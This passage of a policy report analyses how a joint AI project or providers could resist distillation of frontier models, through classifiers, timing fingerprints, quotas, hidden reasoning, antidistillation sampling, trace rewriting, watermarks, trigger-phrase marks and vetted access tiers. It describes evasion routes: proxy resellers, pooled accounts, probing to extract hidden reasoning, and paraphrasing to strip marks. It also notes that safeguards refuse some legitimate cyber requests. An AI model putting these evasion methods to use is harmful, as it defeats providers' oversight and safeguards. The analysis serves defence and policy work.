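The provider would flag about ten honest customers for every distiller. One flag would not be enough to close an account, because the 9 per cent probability of distilling is below the 20 per cent needed in the earlier example of weighing harms. The provider could slow the account down, ask for identification or run a second test. If the second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 99 per cent of the accounts flagged by both would be distilling. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a business that automates one repetitive task could fail both tests for the same reason.

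A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is plausible. Anthropic says its own system's rate is lower, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If such a rate applies to requests rather than accounts, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests could expect up to one wrongful block.

The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, followed by bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. The charges should discourage trial and error. In its September report, Anthropic describes a developer that sent more than 12,000 test requests to find which would extract Claude's reasoning, then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. But even at 10 cents each, 12,000 tests would cost only $1,200, so the bans probably matter more than the charges.

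The 90 to 99 per cent reduction that Anthropic reported in October is encouraging, but the company can count only the extraction it recognises. The figure also concerns hidden reasoning, which Anthropic has protected in other ways as well, so it is weak evidence of how well classifiers protect ordinary answers. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic because of these defences.

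### Tracing whole networks

Closing accounts one at a time achieves little against a proxy reseller that replaces each one. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and then act against all of them together. Shared payment methods, matching technical details and the timing of requests can link the accounts.

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) explains how request timing can reveal accounts that are working together. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before it sends another request. At most eight accounts are ever busy at once, and whenever one falls idle, another soon becomes active. Forty unrelated customers would not take turns like this. A provider can detect the pattern from the times when requests arrive and answers finish, without reading their content.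 It can also estimate the number of programs. If the group sends two requests a second and each program needs four seconds to complete a request and start the next, about 2 × 4 = 8 programs must be running.

Khilar's method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts involved. In earlier work, a test of prompt content had identified only 12 to 31 per cent of a campaign's accounts, though nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. Khilar tested whether timing could find the rest, using a live server and records of real traffic with simulated campaigns added. Starting from a fifth of the accounts, the method needed 20 minutes or less. Given a random campaign account and a random unrelated account, it ranked the campaign account as more suspicious 92 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on how the campaign divided its requests among accounts.

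The method failed to find the campaigns hidden in the real traffic when it had no known accounts to start from. A distiller can also arrange its requests to avoid the pattern. Doing so did not reduce its output when rate limits were loose, but when limits were tight and it could run few requests at once, it got only 55 to 61 per cent of its usual output. Tight limits are therefore more useful to a provider that also studies timing. These results come from one independent researcher's preprint, and 16 of the 68 predictions that Khilar fixed in advance were wrong, so other researchers should repeat the tests.

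A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern as a distillation campaign. Timing can show that accounts use the same software, but the provider needs payment records or other evidence to find out who runs them and why.

The developer also keeps collecting answers while the provider investigates the whole network. At Alibaba's peak, each day of delay would have given it nearly 3 million more exchanges. Khilar quotes Anthropic as saying it now bans distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" after they start. Quick bans limit how many answers the developer collects, but they also show the operator which accounts the provider has recognised, and may leave investigators with less evidence about who was behind them.

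### Sharing information between providers

The joint advisory asks American companies to take three immediate steps: improve detection, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information about campaigns. Sharing matters because a campaign that splits its requests evenly across ten services may look ordinary on each one.

The advisory recommends that model developers, cloud companies and aggregators compare what they see. An aggregator gives customers access to several companies' models through a single API. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, some aggregators automatically hide details about the user, so a model's developer may know only that a request came from the aggregator. The developer and the aggregator could compare records to link a suspicious request to the customer who sent it.

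Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. SecureWorld notes that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for wider sharing, and that the advisory doesn't specify who would bring them together or what legal protection they would have. With wider sharing, a business that one company wrongly flagged could also lose access to every leading model, without knowing which company had flagged it or how to appeal.

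Even if a joint project were the only frontier developer, it would need records from any cloud company or reseller that offered its models. The project could make sharing those records a condition of selling access, a demand that individual companies can't easily make of large cloud providers.

### Answers that other people requested

None of these defences works well when the developer doesn't send the requests itself. Many people reach a model through an app or a routing service, and the company running that service can save each question and answer. Anthropic says some proxy resellers save their users' exchanges without permission and sell them to laboratories. The alleged SenseTime and MiniMax cases both involved intermediaries.

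The provider may see nothing unusual in this traffic. The users are real people asking real questions, each stays within the rate limit, and the app may belong to a registered company. Khilar accepts that a campaign relaying real users' requests may never trigger a content-based alarm. The provider might be able to tell from timing that many accounts share one reseller, but it still couldn't tell whether the reseller was keeping the answers.

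An intermediary app with 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day could record 6 million exchanges a month. These would probably be less valuable than the same number of carefully chosen exchanges, but the developer could discard most of them and keep the hard ones.

A developer can also collect good questions from its own customers, as Xiaomi allegedly did. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model partly for this purpose, since most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began as the trial was ending. The provider could detect those requests, but questions from such a wide range of real users might not look like a distiller's.

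A joint project could serve users directly and forbid intermediaries, but it would reach fewer people because businesses could not build products on its models. It could instead license intermediaries, inspect how they store users' conversations with the models, and withdraw the licence of any intermediary that sells them. But inspectors would struggle to find a secret copy, and users could still sell their own conversations or post them online, as ChatGPT users have done.

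### Quotas for states

A joint project could limit each state's total use as well as each account's, so a laboratory could not get around the national quota by opening more accounts in the same country.

A country's quota would have to be small to prevent distillation. If a tenth of the people in a country of 50 million each sent ten requests a day, the country would need 50 million exchanges a day, and a campaign as large as Alibaba's at its peak would use 6 per cent of that. If the project served only government departments, it might set a quota of 100,000 a day. A campaign on Alibaba's scale would then be impossible, but a state willing to use its whole quota for distillation could collect 1.2 million exchanges in 12 days. Quotas can therefore rule out the largest campaigns if the project gives up wide public access, but they can't rule out small ones even then.

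National quotas would also give governments a reason to police the use of the models in their own countries. Most of the accounts that relayed Moonshot's requests appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so almost 30,000 exchanges a day would have come out of those countries' quotas. This incentive would not work on a government that supported the distillation. The project would also need rules against selling unused quota, because a small state with few users could otherwise supply a laboratory elsewhere.

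Dividing the quotas fairly would be difficult. Shares based on population would fit the goal of sharing benefits, but would give the largest amounts to a few populous states, some of which have strong laboratories. Equal shares would give a country of a million people far more than it could use honestly. The project would also have to allow for emergencies, such as an epidemic in which a health ministry suddenly needed much more help.

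### Accounts that governments vouch for

The project could also ask governments to vouch for customers. A ministry would confirm that a hospital, university or company was real, and would accept responsibility if that customer distilled the project's models. Governments hold company registers, tax records and identity documents, so they could detect many fake customers that a private company would miss.

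Classifiers would be more useful if the project had a smaller group of approved customers. Suppose it had 500 customers, five of them distilling, and used the same classifier as before. One customer in 100 would be a distiller instead of 1 in 10,000, so about 91 per cent of flagged accounts would belong to distillers, compared with 9 per cent in the earlier example. But each customer might be a ministry or university with thousands of users, and a small group of distillers could hide among their colleagues. The institution would have to keep its own records of who sent each request and show them to investigators when asked.

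Having member governments vouch for customers would make it harder for customers to use false identities, but a government that wanted a rival model could vouch for its own laboratory under another name. The project could inspect a random sample of customers and limit how many a new member could approve, though a government could still prepare a convincing front. Vouching would therefore help mainly with governments that wanted to keep their promise but could not watch every company.

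Citizens would also depend on their government's approval. A government could refuse to vouch for opposition newspapers, independent universities or human rights groups. To extend its benefits to them, the project would need another route, perhaps through an independent body, and distillers might try to use that route too.

### Privacy and trust

Monitoring for distillation can reveal what people abroad are working on. In requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude, Anthropic found a Chinese technology company's plans for its most important AI programme, as well as code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. It also found work on a police system that compared people's movements with police records. These users thought they were using Chinese models, and Anthropic publicly described their work.

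A joint project would hold even more sensitive material if foreign ministries, armies and hospitals used its models. The United States would hold most of the votes under MacAskill's plan, so other governments might reasonably fear that it would also use monitoring to gather intelligence. They might keep their important work off the project's models, and would then benefit less from the project and have more reason to build their own models. Ordinary users may worry too. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* mentions a social media user who took Anthropic's attributions to mean that the company could easily identify its customers.

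The project could reduce these fears by checking volume and timing first, as Khilar's method does, and reading prompts only when that check gave a specific reason to. An independent panel could approve each request to read prompts, and could include members chosen by states outside the project. But even timing data would reveal when a ministry was unusually busy, and classifiers without access to the prompts would miss some campaigns.

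The project would also have to decide how long to keep its records. Deleting them after 30 days would limit the harm to users if someone stole the records or a future government misused them. But many distillation campaigns might not come to light until a laboratory released a model. By then, the project would have deleted its answers from a year earlier and could not search the suspected laboratory's training data for them.

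## Can the outputs be made less useful for training?

A provider can also change the answers themselves, which affects every developer who trains on them, including one who buys them from somebody else. It can withhold some of the information behind an answer, alter the text so that a model trained on it learns less, or mark the text so that the provider can later recognise a model trained on it. Each method has worked on small models in at least some tests. There is no good evidence that any of them can stop a capable developer without making the answers worse for honest customers.

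### Hiding the reasoning

Withholding token probabilities changes the answer least, because the customer still gets the same text. It slows distillation and rules out the direct form of on-policy distillation. It also hurts a few honest customers, such as a hospital that uses the probabilities to see how close the model came to a different diagnosis.

Hiding the reasoning trace protects more, since a student model learns a method more easily from the steps than from the answer alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers a summary of the trace followed by the full final answer. A model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a long conversation, so Anthropic sends the customer an encrypted reference, which its API uses to look up the original reasoning when the next request arrives. Some developers still recovered part of the hidden reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic added "preserved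 thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before the reasoning in a conversation.

### Learning from summaries

Even if no developer could recover a hidden trace, a student model could still learn from the summary and the answer. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) distilled one copy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights on a stronger model's full traces, and another on material derived only from summaries and final answers. The second copy did worse at first. After both had gone through reinforcement learning, they scored almost the same on the two harder of three mathematics tests, though training from summaries sometimes led to lower scores on the easiest one.

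Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. Students trained from the Claude and GPT summaries again performed about as well as students trained on full traces. The researchers had no full Gemini traces for comparison.

Reinforcement learning can't teach a student to solve a kind of problem it never gets right, because there is no correct attempt to reward. But if distillation teaches the student enough to succeed in 2 attempts out of 100, reinforcement learning can make those successes common. The training material therefore doesn't have to be as good as the hidden trace. In Javaheri and colleagues' tests, the Llama student averaged 24.3 per cent after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5 per cent after distillation on full traces followed by reinforcement learning.

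Javaheri and colleagues say that earlier tests of defences, including Anthropic's own, measured students immediately after distillation, before any reinforcement learning, so they may have overstated how well the defences work. OpenAI's internal study also found that the advantage of exact traces shrank after reinforcement learning. But Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, and had the resources to run reinforcement learning only on students with up to 3 billion weights. A much larger student near the frontier might gain more from the full traces.

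Hiding the reasoning also makes distillers process the summaries before training on them. Javaheri and colleagues consider this processing cheap compared with reinforcement learning, so it probably wouldn't deter a large laboratory.

### What customers still need to see

A provider can hide how a model reached an answer, but it has to show the answer. A customer who asks for a program needs the code, and a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a distiller may send the same request as the mathematician, and that leaving out steps would hurt both.

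Agents reveal even more. If a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its payment software, the agent opens files, runs tests and edits code on the company's computers. The company can record every step, and the record is a worked example of how to find a fault. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, where customers need to see much of the work. Javaheri and colleagues expect students to learn well from summaries of agents' work too, but they did not test this.

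A joint project could run its agents on its own servers and return only the finished software. A distiller would not see the agent's actions but would still have the code and could write tests for it. Honest customers would have to send the project their files, which many companies and most defence ministries would refuse to do.

Javaheri and colleagues think commercial providers can't remove much information from their answers, because customers would switch to a competitor with more helpful answers. A joint project with the only frontier models would have more freedom to do this. But less helpful answers would also be worth less to states that had given up frontier training in return for access.

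### Antidistillation sampling

A provider can show a trace that makes poor training material instead of hiding the trace. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the teacher picks each token.

The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so Savani and colleagues use a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student. They make a second copy of the proxy and adjust its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen skill, such as mathematics. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies estimate the probability of every possible token. A token gets a high score, Δ, if the worse copy finds it more likely than the original does, because a student that learns to write such tokens should also get worse. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to:

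exp(log p(token) / T + λ × Δ(token))

Here p is the teacher's own probability for the token, T is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose T is 1 and the teacher would write "so" 60 per cent of the time and "thus" 40 per cent. If λ × Δ is −0.5 for "so" and 0.5 for "thus", the probability of "thus" rises to about 64 per cent, which a reader would hardly notice. If the choice were between a correct number at 99.9 per cent and a wrong one at 0.1 per cent, the same adjustment would raise the wrong number only to about 0.3 per cent. But with adjustments of −5 for the correct number and 5 for the wrong one, the wrong number would appear about 96 per cent of the time. The provider therefore has to keep the adjustments small for the text to stay readable, which weakens the defence.

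Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion weights, a Qwen proxy with 3 billion and a Llama student of about the same size as the proxy. With their defence, the teacher could still answer 70 per cent of problems correctly, but training on its traces left the student worse than an undistilled one. When they instead raised the teacher's temperature, its accuracy had to fall to 20 per cent before the student did that badly. The defence worked even though the student and proxy came from different model families, which matters because a provider has to guess which models distillers will use.

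The published examples show what this would mean for a customer. At a setting where the teacher scored 82 per cent, its reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet was readable, apart from some stray words near the end. At a setting where it scored 71 per cent, its answer about a painter's sales began with unrelated words and a statement that it wasn't designed to help with sales calculations, but it then solved the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that tests of such defences should measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable, as well as whether the teacher's answers are right.

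Reinforcement learning can also undo the damage the defence does to students. Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at strengths that reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the 10 and 30 per cent settings did almost as well as one trained on ordinary traces. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher performed too badly to be worth using. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be too much for a commercial provider.

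This test is less decisive than it seems, because the student had only half a billion weights and gained little from distillation. It averaged 40.3 per cent after reinforcement learning alone and 41.6 per cent when the researchers first distilled it on ordinary traces. The defence could remove only about one percentage point of advantage, so the result might have been different with a student that gained more.

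### Rewriting the traces

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher model write its trace normally, then had a second model rewrite it to be less useful for training while keeping the correct final answer and still making sense. To find good instructions for the second model, they had a language model propose many versions and kept the ones that did the most damage to a group of small student models used for testing.

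The results are the strongest so far for any defence of this kind. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20 per cent on two mathematics tests, in one case about 61 per cent lower than a student trained on the originals. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on one test and 22 per cent on the other, because the model that rewrote its traces, gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of its mistakes. That improvement depended on the rewriting model being much larger than the teacher, which had 7 billion weights. A joint project whose own model was the best in the world would have no stronger model to correct it.

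Rewriting the traces could get them past the usual automatic check on training data, because the altered traces keep the right final answer. Ma and colleagues also paraphrased the altered traces before training, and the student models did even worse. Javaheri and colleagues expect paraphrasing to weaken this kind of protection in general, since small patterns in a text often disappear when someone rephrases it. Ma and colleagues used a paraphrasing tool from 2021, so a developer with a modern model might have more success in removing the protection.

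Ma and colleagues only fine-tuned their students, so their experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning would repair the damage. They also assumed that the distiller copies a single teacher, but the Chinese developers in the American agencies' advisory allegedly used several. Mixing in good traces from elsewhere might dilute the bad ones.

A distiller who notices that the traces are harmful can discard them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore proposes altering only a few influential parts of each trace, so that it stays coherent and the changes are harder to detect.

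Honest readers would get the altered traces too. A student teacher who studies a model's working to learn how to explain fractions might learn as badly from it as another model would, and the tests of final answers would not show this. The agencies' advisory suggests altering answers only for suspected distillers, which spares most customers, but a wrongly suspected customer would receive worse material without knowing it. A customer can complain about a closed account or a demand for identification, but a health ministry that received subtly altered answers would have no reason to complain until something went wrong. If it found out, other states would wonder whether their own answers had been altered. A joint project that depends on governments' trust should probably not do this to any member or state in good standing.

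### Marking the text

A text watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. It can help the provider recognise a model trained on its answers, but it doesn't prevent distillation.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. When Claude could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally decides which word it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether a long passage follows the pattern. Google DeepMind tested the method on some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. Anthropic adopted it to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that every Claude model released in the EU from 2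 August 2026 will have machine-readable marking at launch.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a student model fine-tuned on watermarked text reproduces the watermark's pattern in its own writing. "Radioactive" means that the training data leaves detectable traces in the student. Without a watermark, it was hard to tell in realistic conditions whether a model had learned from another's outputs.

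A watermark can be detected in a trained model even when only a small share of the training data carried it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports a p-value of 10^-5 when no more than 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was watermarked. A model that had never seen the watermarked text would match the watermark that well only once in 100,000 tests. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) reports p-values below 10^-30, even when the testers used prompts that were not in the student model's training data.

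A student model can also acquire a mark without training on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a student that learned only from the scores a marked evaluator gave its attempts still acquired a detectable mark. This could help against developers who use a provider's model as a judge. The mark survived further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

Watermarks are weakest in the types of output that the alleged campaigns mostly targeted. A watermark based on word choice needs places where several words would work equally well, and Anthropic says code and exact factual answers have fewer of these, so they carry less of the watermark. Claude's watermark probably remains detectable after light editing, but a complete rewrite removes it. A distiller could therefore have another model rewrite the answers before training on them, with some loss of quality.

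Ma and colleagues tried a different kind of mark that doesn't depend on the statistics of word choice. They had the rewriting model insert an association between a secret trigger and a target phrase into 10 per cent of the traces. To test a suspect model, the provider asks it questions containing the trigger and checks its answers for the phrase. The table shows how often this worked in 100 trials for each student, and how often the test wrongly flagged a student that had not been distilled.

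| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The mark stayed detectable after Ma and colleagues paraphrased the traces or cut out the text around every equals sign, where the association appeared. Both changes also made the students worse at mathematics, so a distiller who tried to remove the mark this way would lose much of the capability it wanted.

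These false-alarm rates are too uncertain to justify a serious penalty. A test that gives no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 3 per cent. Suppose the project tests 50 laboratories, of which 5 have distilled its models, with a test that catches 99 per cent of distillers and wrongly accuses 3 per cent of the others. It would correctly identify about 5 laboratories and wrongly accuse 1 or 2. A laboratory that failed the test would have about a 79 per cent chance of being guilty, below the 90 per cent required in the earlier example of suspending a state. Longer tests or a second kind of mark could reduce the uncertainty.

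### Acting on a match

The project can check a suspect model for a mark only if it can query the model or examine its weights. This is easy for models that Chinese developers publish, but a laboratory that built a model for its country's army would not give the project access.

A match also doesn't show who requested the answers. Claude's watermark contains no information about the customer, and a laboratory with a marked model might have bought its data from a broker. The project could use a different key for each state to show which state's access was used to get the answers. But with 200 keys to check and a threshold of 10^-5 for each, a model that wasn't trained on the project's answers would have about a 1 in 500 chance of matching at least one. The laboratory might also be in a different state from the customer who sold the answers.

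The project would then have to convince other governments. If it published the key, distillers could check whether they had removed the mark, and anyone could forge it. If it kept the key secret, governments would have to trust its claims. A neutral panel could hold the key and run the tests, but its members would be obvious targets for spies.

Developers could keep using a student model even if everyone accepted that it carried the project's mark. A match is therefore useful mainly as evidence for penalties, and only if the project's members are willing and able to impose them. The risk of being identified may be enough to deter laboratories that fear those penalties, even if a determined developer could remove the mark.

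### Checking a model whose reasoning is hidden

Hidden reasoning makes a model harder to check. If a finance ministry asked the project's model whether to sign a trade agreement, its reasoning trace might show that it had used an outdated tariff or given special weight to another country's interests, but a summary might leave this out. Summaries also have some safety benefits, since they reportedly keep models from revealing memorised passwords, but they require the customer to trust whoever produces them.

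A company's customers can compare its model's answers with a competitor's, but members of a joint project might have no equally good model for comparison. Before voting to deploy a model, they would need good evidence about how it behaved, including reasoning that ordinary customers would not see.

The threat of distillation gives providers a reason to hide traces and restrict access, and Savani and colleagues present antidistillation sampling partly as an answer to this problem. If providers could publish traces safely, users would see more. But an altered trace is a poor record of how the model reached its answer, and someone checking a rewritten trace for signs of bias or deception would be studying another model's text. The project would therefore have to keep the original traces, whatever it showed to customers.

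Auditors from several member states could read a sample of the original reasoning traces, and a customer who disputed an answer could ask them to check its reasoning. The traces would often include the customer's secrets, so governments might object to foreign auditors reading them. Letting each state read only its own users' traces would avoid that objection, but would give a state that wanted to distil the model the material the project was trying to hide. Because s1 improved with only 1,000 reasoning traces, even a modest audit could supply useful training data, so the auditors would have to read the traces at a secure site and leave without copies.

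## What can access tiers hold back, and what do they cost?

Rate limits and altered answers restrict people who can already use a model. A joint project can also decide beforehand who may use which model. It defines each access tier by choosing whom to admit, which model to give them, and what the model will do for them. One tier might offer anyone with an email address a two-year-old model that refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens. Another might offer 50 approved disease laboratories the newest model and let them ask about those pathogens.

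The project can find a distiller more easily if it has fewer customers. Offering an older model limits what anyone can learn, including a distiller the project never detects. Refusals protect a skill that a distiller has to ask for directly, but not the general reasoning in the model's other answers.

### Six forms of access

The table compares the six main forms of access a project could offer. The ratings are judgements based on how distillation works, since nobody has measured all six with the same model.

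| Form of access | Benefit delivered | Leakage risked |
|---|---|---|
| Finished results only, such as a drug candidate or a translated archive | High for the problems the project chooses, none for others | Very low for a drug candidate, some translation skill from an archive |
| Consumer product, such as a chat app | Everyday help for many people, but businesses can't build on it | Moderate, since each account supplies limited text |
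| API to an older model | Much of what businesses need, some months late | High, but mostly limited to the older model's abilities |
| API to the newest model | Highest for general work | Highest of any form that keeps the weights private |
| Vetted access to sensitive capabilities | Very high for a few organisations | Few exchanges, but in the most dangerous skills |
| Downloadable weights | High and permanent for anyone with enough chips | The whole model, with no way to recall it |

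Some finished results are more useful for distillation than others. A drug candidate provides almost no training data for a student model, but a translated archive may contain millions of sentences paired with their translations, the kind of data Kim and Rush used to train their student models. A state could use the archive to build a good translation system, but the data would add little to a model's ability in programming or biology. Few governments would object to this, so the project could share most results of this kind freely.

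A chat app lets the provider set limits that suit one person reading and typing. Distillers can get around these limits by pooling subscriptions, as the American agencies say Chinese companies did. An API makes distillation easier because its limits have to be high enough for honest businesses, which also need to send thousands of requests by software.

Higher prices do little to stop distillers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, and $10 for the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol. A developer who collected 1.2 million answers of 8,000 tokens each would pay $384,000 for Astra's and $96,000 for Sol's. A national laboratory could easily afford the difference, but the higher price could keep a small company in a poor country on the weaker model.

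Downloadable weights also give a developer the probabilities that on-policy distillation needs, but the risk still depends on the model's age. Publishing the weights of a three-year-old model might leak less than offering the newest one through an API, because outside developers may already have models better than the old one.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, both released on 9 November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any customer with a paid plan can use Fable. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Fable passes requests touching sensitive parts of cybersecurity or biology to a weaker Opus model. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and Anthropic reserves it for organisations it has checked. Each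 organisation's tier in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program determines which security work it may do with the model.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers used them. The first partners included Microsoft, Google and Cisco, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the company had planned to release Mythos widely in February but delayed it for four months to build protections against misuse. Amodei worried mainly that distillation could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards,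 and did not consider it a serious commercial threat.

Anthropic's main argument for vetting customers is that software cannot reliably detect their intent. In its September report, Anthropic describes researchers who used Claude to work on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. A filter strict enough to stop a poisoner would also stop many drug researchers. Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier abilities in biology.

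Anthropic also says it has not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. How much this proves depends on how many attempts it would notice. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer tried to distil Mythos, and that Anthropic would notice half of such attempts. Hearing that it noticed none should lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent:

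(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

If Anthropic noticed 95 per cent of attempts, the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent. Anthropic would probably notice a large campaign, because Mythos has few customers and Anthropic normally keeps their conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring. Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, over 20 times the roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June. But Anthropic would be much less likely to notice an employee of an approved organisation selling saved exchanges, because the requests would be genuine.

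Distillers may also have ignored Mythos because they didn't need it. Outside cybersecurity and biology, Fable gives paying customers the same abilities, and the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to Chinese developers mostly targeted its Opus models, which are weaker than both. A developer that could learn so much from models anyone can buy had little reason to pose as a security company to get Mythos. The lack of detected attempts on Mythos is therefore weak evidence that vetting would stop a developer that couldn't get the abilities it wanted any other way.

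Zhipu's attempt to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills is better evidence, because Anthropic saw the company try and then give up. The results may have been poor because Fable passes sensitive requests to a weaker model. But Zhipu could switch to models it considered less well guarded. If a joint project had no rivals, a laboratory in Zhipu's position would have more reason to persist, and might accept poor results or spend far more on getting around the safeguards.

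One of Zhipu's substitutes, Claude Opus 4.6, was an older model from Anthropic itself. A distiller can look for the least protected model in a provider's range, so a joint project would have to protect the sensitive skills of every model it still offered, or withdraw the old ones. Otherwise a government could use the cheap, widely available tier to get what the expensive one blocked.

### How OpenAI limits Astra

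On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would sell GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers but give only a small group of testers its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safety policy classes this ability as Critical, and Astra was its first model to reach that level. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that the testers included the US government and critical infrastructure companies, though OpenAI declined to name the companies.

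Other security specialists can apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. OpenAI introduced two tiers in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue is for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for cybersecurity, which customers may use to test how an attacker could break into a system. The table shows OpenAI's terms at the end of November. Under the standard safeguards, a model refuses many cybersecurity requests, including some legitimate ones.

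| Model | Ordinary customers | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for Blue users in organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
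| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Red approval doesn't cover every model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find and test software flaws, to a small group of customers on 5 November. At the end of the month, Red customers still needed separate approval to use it. OpenAI said in September that Blue customers would get Astra's advanced abilities after the first testers, but nearly three months later most were still under the standard safeguards.

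The conditions of access would also hinder some methods that distillers have used. Customers may not resell Daybreak access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for outside users. OpenAI's guidance to applicants requires an individual who wants Blue to verify their identity, buy a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key. Individuals can't apply for Red. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through the API must come from approved networks, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, so someone who stole a customer's API key would struggle to use it from elsewhere.

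OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary subscribers on 17 November, 12 days after GPT-6 Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* says this put abilities comparable to the restricted model's on open sale, and warns banks that attackers now have the same tools as defenders. According to Infobae, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine in 53.5 per cent of attempts in an internal test, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But the PYMNTS article overlooks the safeguards. OpenAI also tightened the default limits, and says the new model is less useful than its predecessor for permitted cybersecurity work.

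Only imperfect safeguards now keep the public from those abilities. Infobae reports that in early tests GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules, and that OpenAI adjusted the limits on what they refuse. A provider that releases a powerful model with a skill blocked depends on that block working every day, which it would not have to do if it kept the model back for six months.

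OpenAI designed these tiers to prevent hacking, so they do little to stop distillation of other capabilities. An ordinary subscriber can still collect Astra's answers on mathematics, programming and business. The Information's sources said that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their latest models largely on Astra's answers. If so, the two developers did this while the cybersecurity restrictions were in force.

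### Holding back the newest model

A joint project could keep its best model for its own staff and offer outsiders an older one. If the offered model is D months behind the best, and outsiders need R months to match a model they can query, they stay about D + R months behind the project's best.

Suppose the project finishes a model in January and offers it to outsiders in July, so D is 6. If the outsiders need four months to match it, they reach that level in November, 10 months (6 + 4) after the project did. If the project had offered the model immediately, they would have been four months behind.

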